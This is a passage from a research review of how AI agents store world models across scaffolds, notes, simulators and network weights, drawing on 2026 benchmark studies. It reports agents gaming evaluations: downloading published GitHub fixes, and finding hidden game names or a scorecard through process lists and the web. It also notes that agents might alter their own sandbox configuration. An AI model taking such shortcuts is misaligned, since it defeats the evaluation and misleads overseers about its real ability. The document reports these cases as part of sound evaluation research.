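Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added the missing control by repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven networks in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems in public software projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the network changed 26%.

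On 445 other tasks, the data ruled out a gap larger than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two scaffolds running the same network. A single run can be misleading. In Liu and Han's first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which would have looked like a real difference without the first run.

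A few combinations did differ reliably. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14. Other benchmarks from 2026 report larger gaps still:

| Benchmark | Network | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness-Bench | Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) |
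| Claw-SWE-Bench | Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% (GenericAgent) | 62.8% (Hermes Agent) |
| PolyWorkBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% (Codex) | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) |

These gaps are unusually wide. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten networks in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks involving documents, records and code. For nine of the networks, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. Networks with higher average scores tended to vary less across scaffolds. Each network attempted each task only once per scaffold, so some of the variation is probably noise.

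*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 350 software problems in several programming languages. GLM 5.1 scored between 62.9% and 73.1% across seven scaffolds, a much narrower spread than Qwen 3.6-flash's. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long workflows across several languages, found that scores across the same four scaffolds varied by less than one point for GLM 5.1 and by more than 22 points for Opus 4.8. The Terminal-Bench scores come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that compared existing leaderboard entries. Different teams submitted those entries, so settings other than the scaffold may also differ.

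Some of the large gaps have little to do with a model of the environment. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 with two versions of the adapter that connects a scaffold to the benchmark. The network solved 19.3% of the problems with a bare version and 71.2% with the full one. With the bare version, the benchmark could not apply 69.1% of the submitted changes to the software, so the network might have understood many of those problems well.

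Liu and Han trace OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B to a similar cause. When a reply reached the length limit, Claude Code asked the network to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and all but one failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the losses, but too few to rule out chance.

### Familiar environments and new ones

One explanation for the contrast is that a network's weights already contain much of what it needs to predict how software behaves, while an agent has to discover the rules of a new game by playing it. Training includes large amounts of code, so a network can interpret a Python error or predict what a test command will do. If this explanation is right, losing the record of earlier steps should lower scores more in a new game than in a software project. This is consistent with the results, in which Astra lost at least 36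 points when it had to rely on its own notes, while switching coding scaffolds usually changed scores by a few points.

Fox and colleagues found that their agent did well on some games with or without the log, because the current board largely showed how the puzzle worked. The log helped most when the board left out something important. In the maze game with two blocks, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In another game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to know that path. All these games were new to the agent, so novelty alone cannot explain why only some of them required the log.

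A network's training data probably includes a good deal about NetHack, a dungeon game first released in the 1980s, but the computer generates a different dungeon for each random seed. The weights can therefore supply general rules, such as what a potion does, but not where the stairs are in a particular dungeon or what killed the agent last time. Fox and colleagues had agents play five episodes in a row with the same seed and kept the log throughout. In the first episode, the log made only a modest difference. After five, GPT-5.6's best episode averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, on a scale that estimates a player's progress towards winning.

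A familiar kind of environment can therefore still contain new facts that the system has to store outside the weights. Software projects also contain new facts, but a coding agent rarely has to remember them because it can reopen a file at any time, and the changes it has made are still on disk. Rereading uses tokens but doesn't lower the agent's score. An ARC-AGI-3 agent usually has to take an action to see what a key does, and RHAE penalises every extra action. The small effects in coding could come from easy access to files as much as from knowledge in the weights.

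The scaffolds in the coding studies also differ less in what they preserve. mini-SWE-agent keeps the entire conversation until it no longer fits in the context, while Claude Code and OpenCode compact it. None makes the network rely on just a few notes it wrote itself. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts ended because the conversation no longer fit. Most of those were on tasks that the other two scaffolds also failed, so few would probably have succeeded with better context management.

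Public projects are also an imperfect test of what the weights contain because their fixes are already published. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen networks downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access, but the same projects could have appeared in the networks' training data.

Existing comparisons change the tasks, the scoring and the scaffolds all at once. A better test would change only how familiar the environment is, keeping the same two scaffolds and the same scoring. For example, an agent could play a well-known puzzle game and a version with altered rules, with the same moves and the same hidden information. In each game, one scaffold would keep the full history and the other would discard it. If discarding the history lowered the score much more in the altered game, that would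 be good evidence that the weights had supplied the familiar rules.

### Reading a low score

Suppose the grid-game agent does well in one scaffold, but in another it keeps walking into the grey wall after the wall returns. The second scaffold may have deleted the frames that showed the five-move rule. The agent may have the rule in its context but fail to count ahead when it plans a route. Or it may never have worked out the rule, because the scaffold gave it no convenient way to compare frames. All three failures could produce the same score, but the system had the information and lost it only in the first.

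High scores also leave it unclear where the world model sits. AVO adds memory, tools and a supervisor to Opus 5, and any of these could explain part of its success. The supervisor might help the agent explore without storing any facts about the game. Even retained reasoning could help in several ways, because it preserves plans and unfinished calculations along with predictions about what each key will do.

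Whole-scaffold comparisons can still refute some claims about a network. ARC Prize's results show that Astra's failures in the Standard harness were not due to a fixed inability to learn those games. They don't show how much of the improvement came from remembering the rules and how much from remembering a plan. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) addresses that kind of question by comparing four versions of one agent that differ in fewer parts.

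## Experiments that add or remove one part of the scaffold

Rodionov's first ARC-AGI-3 agent wrote a program that predicted the game, checked it against everything recorded so far, kept simplifying it and used it to plan. It played fairly well, but nobody could tell which of these steps helped. His later study tests the steps separately, and other groups have since run similar experiments that add or remove a single part of a scaffold.

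### How a program can serve as the world model

For the grid game with the yellow cell, the core of an executable world model could be a function like this:

```python
def world_model_engine(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    x, y = state["block"]
    dx, dy = MOVES[action["name"]]
    target = (x + dx, y + dy)
    wall_up = state["moves_left"] == 0
    if not (wall_up and target == state["wall"]):
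        new["block"] = target
    if new["block"] == state["yellow"]:
        new["moves_left"] = 5
    else:
        new["moves_left"] = max(0, state["moves_left"] - 1)
    done = new["block"] == state["exit"]
    return new, "LEVEL_COMPLETED" if done else "RUNNING"
```

The game is invented, but the function follows Rodionov's interface. It takes a state and a key press, and returns the next state and whether the level is over. The variable `moves_left` is the count that no frame displays. Companion files reconstruct the starting state, draw any state as a frame, and use the program to search for a series of keys that finishes the level.

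After every change, the agent is supposed to run the checking program, which compares each drawn frame with the recorded one, cell by cell. If the agent had written 4 instead of 5, the drawn wall would return one move early, and the check would report the mismatch, but only if the agent had at some point waited for the wall to return. A program that passes the check agrees with every move made so far but may still be wrong about moves the agent has never tried.

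The plan executor checks the program's predictions for those untried moves by running a plan in the program and the real game side by side. It stops at the first wrong prediction, so if a ten-move plan goes wrong at the second move, the agent doesn't waste the other eight. Rodionov's first prompts told the agent to use the executor as early as possible, although the agent could still press keys directly.

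Many programs can reproduce a short record. An agent could write one rule for the yellow cell on level one and another for the yellow cell on level two, pass every check, and have no rule for level three. Rodionov's controller therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with shared rules. This prompting is a rough substitute for the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that gives the shortest total length for the explanation plus the observations encoded with it.

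With GPT-5.5 at high effort, this agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games and finished 15 of them. With GPT-5.4 it scored 41.29% and finished 8. Outages or usage limits cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 games. Rodionov kept the scores reached by then, because rerunning those games would have thrown out mostly slow, struggling attempts. Results varied a lot on single games, and on ft09 GPT-5.4 scored 100% while GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong rule early and then keeps refining it.

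### Four versions of one agent

The first study had no version without a program to compare against. For the second, Rodionov rebuilt the agent in a simpler form and added requirements step by step:

- The text version must keep a written description of the game's rules in a file.
- The executable version must also keep a program and planning code, organised however the agent likes.
- The simplification version adds the simplifying prompts, up to four each time the agent hands back control.
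- The verification version adds fixed files for the program, the checking programs and a requirement to reproduce recorded frames exactly.

All four versions run in Codex with a command line, Python and a folder that lasts for the whole game. Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games in each of four settings. The brackets show how many of the 25 games and 183 levels were left unfinished.

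| Version | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 34.16% (19/85) | 40.67% (18/71) | 58.85% (13/36) | 72.51% (6/17) |
| Executable | 33.54% (17/92) | 44.72% (16/73) | 51.16% (13/53) | 69.70% (9/17) |
| Simplification | 30.60% (20/88) | 53.10% (14/59) | 58.35% (11/34) | 73.09% (6/14) |
| Verification | 39.16% (18/78) | 53.72% (13/45) | 65.64% (7/22) | 74.78% (5/12) |

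The network and its effort level often affected the score more than the version did. The average score across the four versions rises from 34% in the first column to 73% in the last, while the best and worst versions within a column differ by 5 to 14 points.

Requiring a program did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the executable version by 7.7 points at high effort and 2.8 at extra high. Rodionov argues that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. The simplifying prompts raised the score in three settings but lowered it by 2.9 points in the weakest, perhaps because rewriting a model that isn't yet stable can damage it.

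The verification version scored highest in every setting, beating the simplification version by 0.6 to 8.6 points. It also used the most computation. Rodionov measures this in cost tokens, which count output tokens in full, new input tokens at one sixth and reused input tokens at one sixtieth, in line with OpenAI's prices. The totals below are in millions.

| Version | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
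|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.30 | 97.65 | 63.17 | 68.16 |
| Executable | 66.38 | 103.59 | 53.87 | 74.02 |
| Simplification | 127.27 | 176.51 | 138.06 | 163.47 |
| Verification | 147.65 | 204.01 | 205.10 | 222.06 |

Together, the two tables suggest that verification is an inefficient way to gain points. With GPT-5.5, the text version at extra high effort scored 72.51% using 68 million cost tokens, while the verification version at high effort scored 65.64% using 205 million. Some of verification's lead in each setting may come from the extra work the agent does. The experiment can't separate the effect of checking from that of the fixed files added with it, and it didn't test verification without the simplifying prompts.

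Chance also affects the results, because each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, verification beat text on ten games, lost on ten and tied on five. One of the losses was r11l, where it scored 4.76% after scoring 85.93% at lower effort. That drop alone lowered its average by more than 3 points. Still, if the four versions were equally good, verification would come first in all four settings only about once in 256 times. It probably helps, but these runs can't show how much.

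### What the strongest network did with text alone

Rodionov then ran the text and verification versions with GPT-5.6 Sol, after making the same updates to both scaffolds.

| Effort | Version | Score | Levels unfinished | Actions | Cost tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Text | 92.34% | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| Extra high | Verification | 98.97% | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Max | Text | 95.97% | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
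| Max | Verification | 98.77% | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At max effort, the text version finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. One game accounted for about half of its shortfall from 100%. So the strongest network Rodionov tested could complete these games efficiently without being required to write, simplify or check a simulator.

This result is about the requirement, and the text agent still had resources besides its weights. It had a command line and Python, so it could write a short simulation at any time and reuse the code later from its own conversation. It kept its notes on disk, and its conversation continued from level to level. In its prompt, as in the others, its main job was to build and maintain a world model. The experiment therefore compares ways of keeping a model outside the weights and does not test an agent that keeps no such model.

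In the grid game, for example, the text agent might write "the wall returns after five moves" in its file and count the moves in its reasoning, or it might find a route by running a ten-line script that it then discards. Both approaches would meet the text version's requirements, but in the second a program would make the predictions.

### Taking the program out of Schema

Another removal experiment suggests the opposite. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator-writing scaffold that scored about 99% on the public games. It also tests the scaffold with parts removed, using Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the highest human action counts and allowing 2,000 actions per game.

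| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Prose in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No checks against recorded play | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

Each removal lowered the score by at least 10 points. The agents' records from two levels may explain why. On one level, the agent had to fit together pieces that it could move and rotate. The version with prose kept reconsidering how the connectors worked and took 1,219 actions, while the complete version listed the possible arrangements in code and took 279. On the other level, the version without planning tools had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded transitions. It still needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete version, because it worked out its routes by hand.

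The version that didn't check predictions during play scored 6 points lower than the version with no program. In one game it treated a refuelling station as reusable and continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction. Across the ten games, 58% of its actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed. An unchecked program may be worse than none, but each game counts for a tenth of the score, so one or two games could account for the difference.

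Several things could explain why this differs from Rodionov's results. The networks differ, and long searches probably help more in these ten games than in the full set. The plan executor also does not appear in Rodionov's later prompts, although it was in the verification version's folder, so his agents may not have used the part whose removal hurt Schema most.

A program may also become more useful as play gets longer. Zeng and colleagues ran Schema with GPT-6 Astra for 36 hours in MazeBench, a maze of 256 rooms containing 100 gems. Around action 2,600, the agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 compactions later, it used the rule to plan a 38-move route across new ice, and every move went as predicted. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept notes in prose had 6,133 lines. At action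 20,673, Schema had collected 30 gems, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex had collected 23.

### Leaks and familiar games

An experiment that removes a part can mislead if the agent finds a replacement that the experimenter doesn't notice. In Rodionov's early set-ups, an agent could discover a game's real name from the list of running processes or from the game server, and it could search the web. One GPT-5.5 run appears to have downloaded a scorecard or something related to it. He found that simpler agents were more likely to use these leaks, which would make a missing part look unnecessary. His preliminary runs had suggested that simpler agents did about as well, but he set those runs aside because of the leaks.

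For the published results, he hid the names, blocked second copies of the game, and cut off web search and general internet access. He calls these engineering controls, not a proof of security, because a capable agent might still alter its own configuration.

Sealing the container doesn't remove anything the networks learned about the games in training. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data could include descriptions or recordings of play. A network might recognise a game from its frames even without its name. This could produce the result Rodionov found, because a network that already knew the rules would have less use for a program of its own. GPT-5.4, the only network he doesn't list as newer than the games, scored 5 points higher with verification than with text at high effort and 13 points higher at extra high. But it is also the weakest network,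 so it may just have needed more help.

Simple memorisation seems unlikely to explain most of Sol's success. In OpenAI's tests, Sol scored below 40% on the same public games even with its reasoning retained. A network that had memorised the solutions should have done better, although partial familiarity might still help an agent with more tools. There is also evidence from games that are not public. In ARC Prize's tests, the later GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the semi-private set without an outside program, though it still had its context.

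### Offering an exact simulator as a tool

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a finished simulator, whereas Rodionov's agents had to build their own. Before acting, an agent could try a move in an exact copy of the environment and see the result. Because the copy was exact, simulator errors couldn't explain an agent's failures.

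Nine networks that can read images attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. Each network did the tasks once with no knowledge of the simulator and once with the option of using it.

| Network | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Cases in which it used the simulator |
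|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six models did worse with the simulator, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. Low use doesn't fully explain the losses, because Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every case and lost 8 points. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered the average on every task. GPT-5 had the best results, improving from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, where one wrong step ends the attempt, and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

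In many of the failures, the agents planned repeatedly without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often also succeeded less often, but the calls may not have been the cause, since an agent that is already struggling has more reason to make them. The drop when agents were forced to use the simulator is better evidence that the calls did harm.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Apart from the Llama models, which used it more often, the models used the simulator in fewer than 10% of cases, GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed.

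The exact, live copy of the game is a world model kept in a tool. It contains every transition probability, yet most of these agents still played no better. A model in a tool affects what the system does only if something calls the tool and acts on the answer. If an agent never consults the copy, the questioner's procedure can't recover the copy's probabilities from the agent's choices. In Schema, a search routine tries out sequences of moves in the program, whereas Qian and colleagues left the network to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the result. The networks they tested are one or two years old, and newer ones may handle such a tool better.

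Developers of small ARC-AGI-3 agents have had similar trouble with added parts. In a competition round that ended in June, Tufa Labs won with The Duck, in which the open network Qwen 3.6 27B plays by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the team found that the network did worse with hand-made tools and better when it improvised. The team credited its gains to images of the board and to better networks. The third-place entry included a component that proposes several moves and another that picks among them, but its best run had both switched off. ARC Prize gives no scores for these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

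### Scaffolds that networks write for themselves

People made Tufa Labs' tools, but in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), networks wrote the whole scaffold. Each network used a general coding tool to build a scaffold, then played five development games through it. The network received the records and scores and revised the scaffold twice. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on those five games and on 20 others whose results the network never saw. They ran this process three times for each of nine combinations of network and effort, for a total of 27 separate lines of development.

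After two revisions, the average score on the development games had risen by 8.42 points. On the other 20 games it had risen by 2.80, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero or a useful gain. Fifteen lines improved and twelve got worse. Small changes are hard to distinguish from noise, because scores from ten tests of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Some large changes recurred in repeated tests, where one line again gained about 31 points and another again lost about 17.

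None of the networks kept its existing scaffold, although the rules allowed it. When Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version that did best on the development games, the gain on the other games rose to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

Code revised after five games can include general methods that apply to a sixth, such as a better way to compare frames, but not the sixth game's rules. A scaffold that changes during play can adapt to the game being played. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting an agent update its memory and, in one version, its skills and tools.

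The scaffolds that networks wrote also gave the networks less information during play. The scaffolds that Claude Opus 5 wrote at extra high effort averaged 39.95% on the 20 games after both revisions. They relied mostly on code written in advance and called the network only 14 to 18 times per game. Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann, Vahdati and a third colleague developed with human guidance, scored 100% with the same network and effort. It keeps a complete record of play and calls the network roughly 600 to 1,060 times per game.

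Lehmann and Vahdati also had some networks play through scaffolds that other networks had written. Scaffolds by GPT-5.6 Sol did not raise the scores of two weaker players, Terra and Luna, so the playing network limited those systems' scores. Scaffolds by Anthropic's Sonnet still scored near zero when Sol played through them, so the problem was in the scaffold code.

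## Inspecting what agents write down and what the network knows alone

An agent's notes and programs are mostly plain text, so researchers can look for a world model by reading them instead of inferring one from scores. The network is harder to inspect. Researchers can remove its tools and saved notes and ask it to predict what an environment will do next, or search its internal activity for information about the environment.

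### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra chooses which notes to carry forward in its visible replies. ARC Prize found that the model kept dense notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up during play. Three of the published examples come from s5i5, a game in which on-screen controls rotate coloured mechanisms and change their lengths.

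| Astra's note | Likely meaning | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| `L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…` | On level 8, the hub is at rotation 2 and the colour-14 mechanism has length 1 | Current state |
| `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)` | The control at (39, 4) shortens colour 9, the one at (49, 18) rotates, and the one at (59, 11) lengthens colour 14 | Effects of actions |
| `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` | Extend colour 8 to length 3, then retract colour 10 to 2, then shorten colour 8 to 1 | Plan |

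Only the note about controls is a world model in the predictive sense. From that note and the fact that the colour-14 mechanism has length 1, we can predict that a click at (59, 11) will make the mechanism longer. The note about level 8 describes the game but isn't enough by itself to predict anything. The plan lists changes to make. Astra presumably needed predictions to choose those changes, but the plan doesn't include them.

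Even together, these three notes don't specify how far one click extends a mechanism, what happens if it meets an obstacle, or which way the hub points at `q2`. Astra has to get these details from the current frame, other notes, its own reasoning or its weights.

In another game, wa30, Astra wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which gives the turn number and the player's position, load and direction. In the grid game with the yellow cell, a turn count like this would help an agent work out when the wall returns.

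When Astra had a sandbox for running code, it put its rules into programs. In the PRO-LONG scaffold, it played a maze game with guards and patrols. It started with `maze_solver.py`, added files for combat and for moving patrols, and wrote `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against the game.

### Whether the symbols are the model

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls ARC Prize's findings "extraordinarily vindicating". Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent nearly a decade campaigning for symbolic world models, which represent the world with explicit symbols and rules. He reads the findings as evidence that an OpenAI product now creates and manipulates such models. But he calls his reaction very tentative, because nobody has shown how robust the ability is and little is known about how the system works.

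The notes are symbolic, but the network wrote them, and they have no effect until the network reads them and works out what they imply. *From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that a language model's world model is in its activations, the network's internal activity, and that the text is only an interface. It supports this with the network trained on Othello moves, whose activations encode the whole board with more than 99% accuracy.

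A scaffolded agent's world model seems to depend on both its notes and its activations. If the scaffold deleted `14+=(59,11)` and Astra had no other record of that control, Astra would have to find it again, so the note stores that fact. But a program that didn't know the shorthand couldn't use the note. Astra's notes are therefore good evidence that the system keeps a symbolic world model, but much weaker evidence that the network computes by manipulating symbols internally.

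### Wrong theories in the record

A written world model can also be wrong. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier networks, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the traces with it, and checked the findings by hand.

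In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the incorrect theory that a click teleports the active character. The level was forgiving enough for the clicks to work anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. Someone who saw only the first win could easily have thought the agent had learned the correct rule.

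In other games, Opus observed the right details but didn't combine them. By its sixth step in cd82, it had seen one key rotate a container and another pour or dip paint. It never worked out that it needed to turn the container to match the target and then dip.

GPT-5.5 was more likely to write down the right idea and then not commit to it. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concludes that Opus formed a confident but wrong theory from its observations, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty forming one at all. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so its traces come from separate runs with prompts for fuller explanations and may not match its reasoning in the test itself.

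These failures affect the results of each inspection method. Opus acted on its false theory, so a procedure that infers a world model from Opus's choices would probably recover a false one. GPT-5.5 didn't act on the mirror idea, so the same procedure might miss it, even though anyone could read it in the trace.

### Why notes can mislead about location

A correct note can still be a poor guide to where the rest of the world model is, because notes can leave out whatever their reader can fill in. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a memory that does this deliberately. A trained predictor, separate from the language model, forecasts each part of the next observation. The memory stores a part only if the estimated harm from getting it wrong outweighs the burden of storing it. When the agent recalls the episode, the predictor fills in the rest.

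MemoWM stored 53.9% less per experience than the most compact competing system, yet its average accuracy was 42.4%, 2.6 points above the best competitor's. With stronger predictors, it had to store less. A short notes file may similarly mean that the agent's other parts already contain a lot of knowledge. In the grid game, an agent might write down the yellow cell's effect but not that walls block movement, because its weights already lead it to expect that.

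An agent may also never read its notes. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes a coding agent that didn't consult any of four relevant notes in its store over 114 turns, even though it had working lookup tools and instructions about using its memory. When the scaffold put index entries for the notes directly into the context, the agent in one run opened all three entries within seconds. Someone inspecting the store in the run without the index would have found useful knowledge that the agent never used.

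Astra's shorthand might also mean little to another network, like the earlier example of notes in a private code. In the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra did best, the scaffold also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Rules missing from the visible notes could be in that reasoning.

### Editing a note to see whether behaviour follows

Researchers can test whether an agent uses a note by changing only the note and checking whether the agent behaves differently. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) did this with agents that had spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Every hour, the scaffold cleared the context and reset the island, leaving only the agent's files.

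The researchers then gave each of the 13 agents an hour on each of four tasks. Eight of them built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of 13 agents that had started with empty memory files. Both groups had the same weights, so the experienced agents' advantage came from their files.

The island starts with only 12 blocks, enough for two such towers. To get more blocks, an agent has to throw a rock hard enough to create them. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files and ran the agent five times on each task. Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks stayed the same. The erased text included a prediction about what an action does, so the researchers removed part of a world model by editing files.

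Another agent had written in its notes that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built taller towers after the researchers erased the note. A third agent had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the island's designers had not known. Without its notes on this, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. The weights presumably contain enough physics to suggest the trick, but this agent needed its notes to use it quickly.

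This kind of test can miss notes that an agent uses but can easily replace. Experienced and inexperienced agents did about equally well on the task of building the tallest single tower. Cloos and colleagues suggest that an hour may be long enough to learn the necessary skills from scratch. They also edited the files of only three agents, which they had selected.

Deleting a note can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to its content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of agent that store full records of earlier attempts, short summaries of lessons, or both. Emptying the records or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made the agents much worse. Corrupting the summaries, or replacing them with symbols such as "%$#&", usually made little difference.

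One of these agents stored only summaries. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols had little effect. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having some text in that place. A researcher who tried only deletion would have concluded that the agent was using the lessons in the summaries.

Zhao and colleagues give three reasons why agents ignore summaries: many are vague, the networks rely more on the current attempt than on retrieved lessons, and in some tasks the weights already contain enough information. On 100 questions that each require several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 correctly with intact experience and between 63 and 65 with each altered version. The notes on the island, by contrast, described specific techniques for a world that did not exist when the network was trained, which may be why erasing them had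 such a large effect.

A stronger test replaces a note with one that calls for different behaviour. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests robots that act partly on their history by substituting the history of an episode with the opposite target while keeping the current input the same. The robots' later behaviour shifted towards the target in the substituted history. In some runs, the immediate movements were ambiguous and the effect appeared only later, so checking just the next action would have missed it.

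In the grid game, a researcher could change "five moves" to "three moves" in the notes file. If the agent uses the note, it should then treat the wall as closed after three moves, and go back to five when the researcher restores the original. It may also correct the note after seeing the wall stay down longer than expected. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tracks whether a misleading memory changes an action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers.

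The result can also depend on how believable the false note is. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrites its text memory overnight, and the experimenters corrupt some of the material. For some questions, the answer appeared in several places and at least one copy was left intact. The agent answered 79% of these correctly when random text replaced the other copies, but only 40% when the other copies contained plausible wrong details. A researcher who inserted nonsense might therefore conclude that an agent didn't depend on its notes, when it had recognised the nonsense and used another copy.

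An agent may follow a false note in its memory even when it has better information. In one example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory contains a rule linking the word "Tuesday" with doubling. Given a problem whose answer is 61, the agent doubles it to 122, even though it later recognises that 61 is correct. Its final answer reflects the rule in its memory rather than what the network could work out by itself.

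### Predicting the next state without tools

The most direct test of the network alone is to give it the history so far and an action, and have it predict what the environment will do next. The test doesn't require planning, so a network that predicts well but chooses actions badly can still pass.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave this test to networks in five text environments. The table shows how often the networks' predictions exactly matched the real response, including whether the task was complete. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no special training for the test and saw either no examples or three. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller network, was trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions, or 160,000 samples for the software tools.

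| Environment | GPT-5, no examples | GPT-5, three examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 35.1% | 67.1% | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 13.1% | 49.4% | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 9.2% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 46.1% | 65.9% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
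| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The results without special training suggest that ordinary training gives networks a useful but incomplete model of these environments. According to Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), this may be because internet text includes many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A network that learns to predict the next word therefore also gets practice at predicting what actions do.

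The scores probably understate what the networks know, because a prediction has to match the real response exactly. A network that correctly predicts that a drawer will open but words it differently gets no credit. Some of GPT-5's jump from 13% to 49% in the science environment may come from learning how the environment phrases its responses, since three examples show that phrasing but are unlikely to teach most of the environment's rules. These networks date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

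Small errors matter more when a network has to predict a long sequence. If errors were independent, a network that was right 77% of the time would get ten predictions in a row right only 7% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so about 99% of the time.

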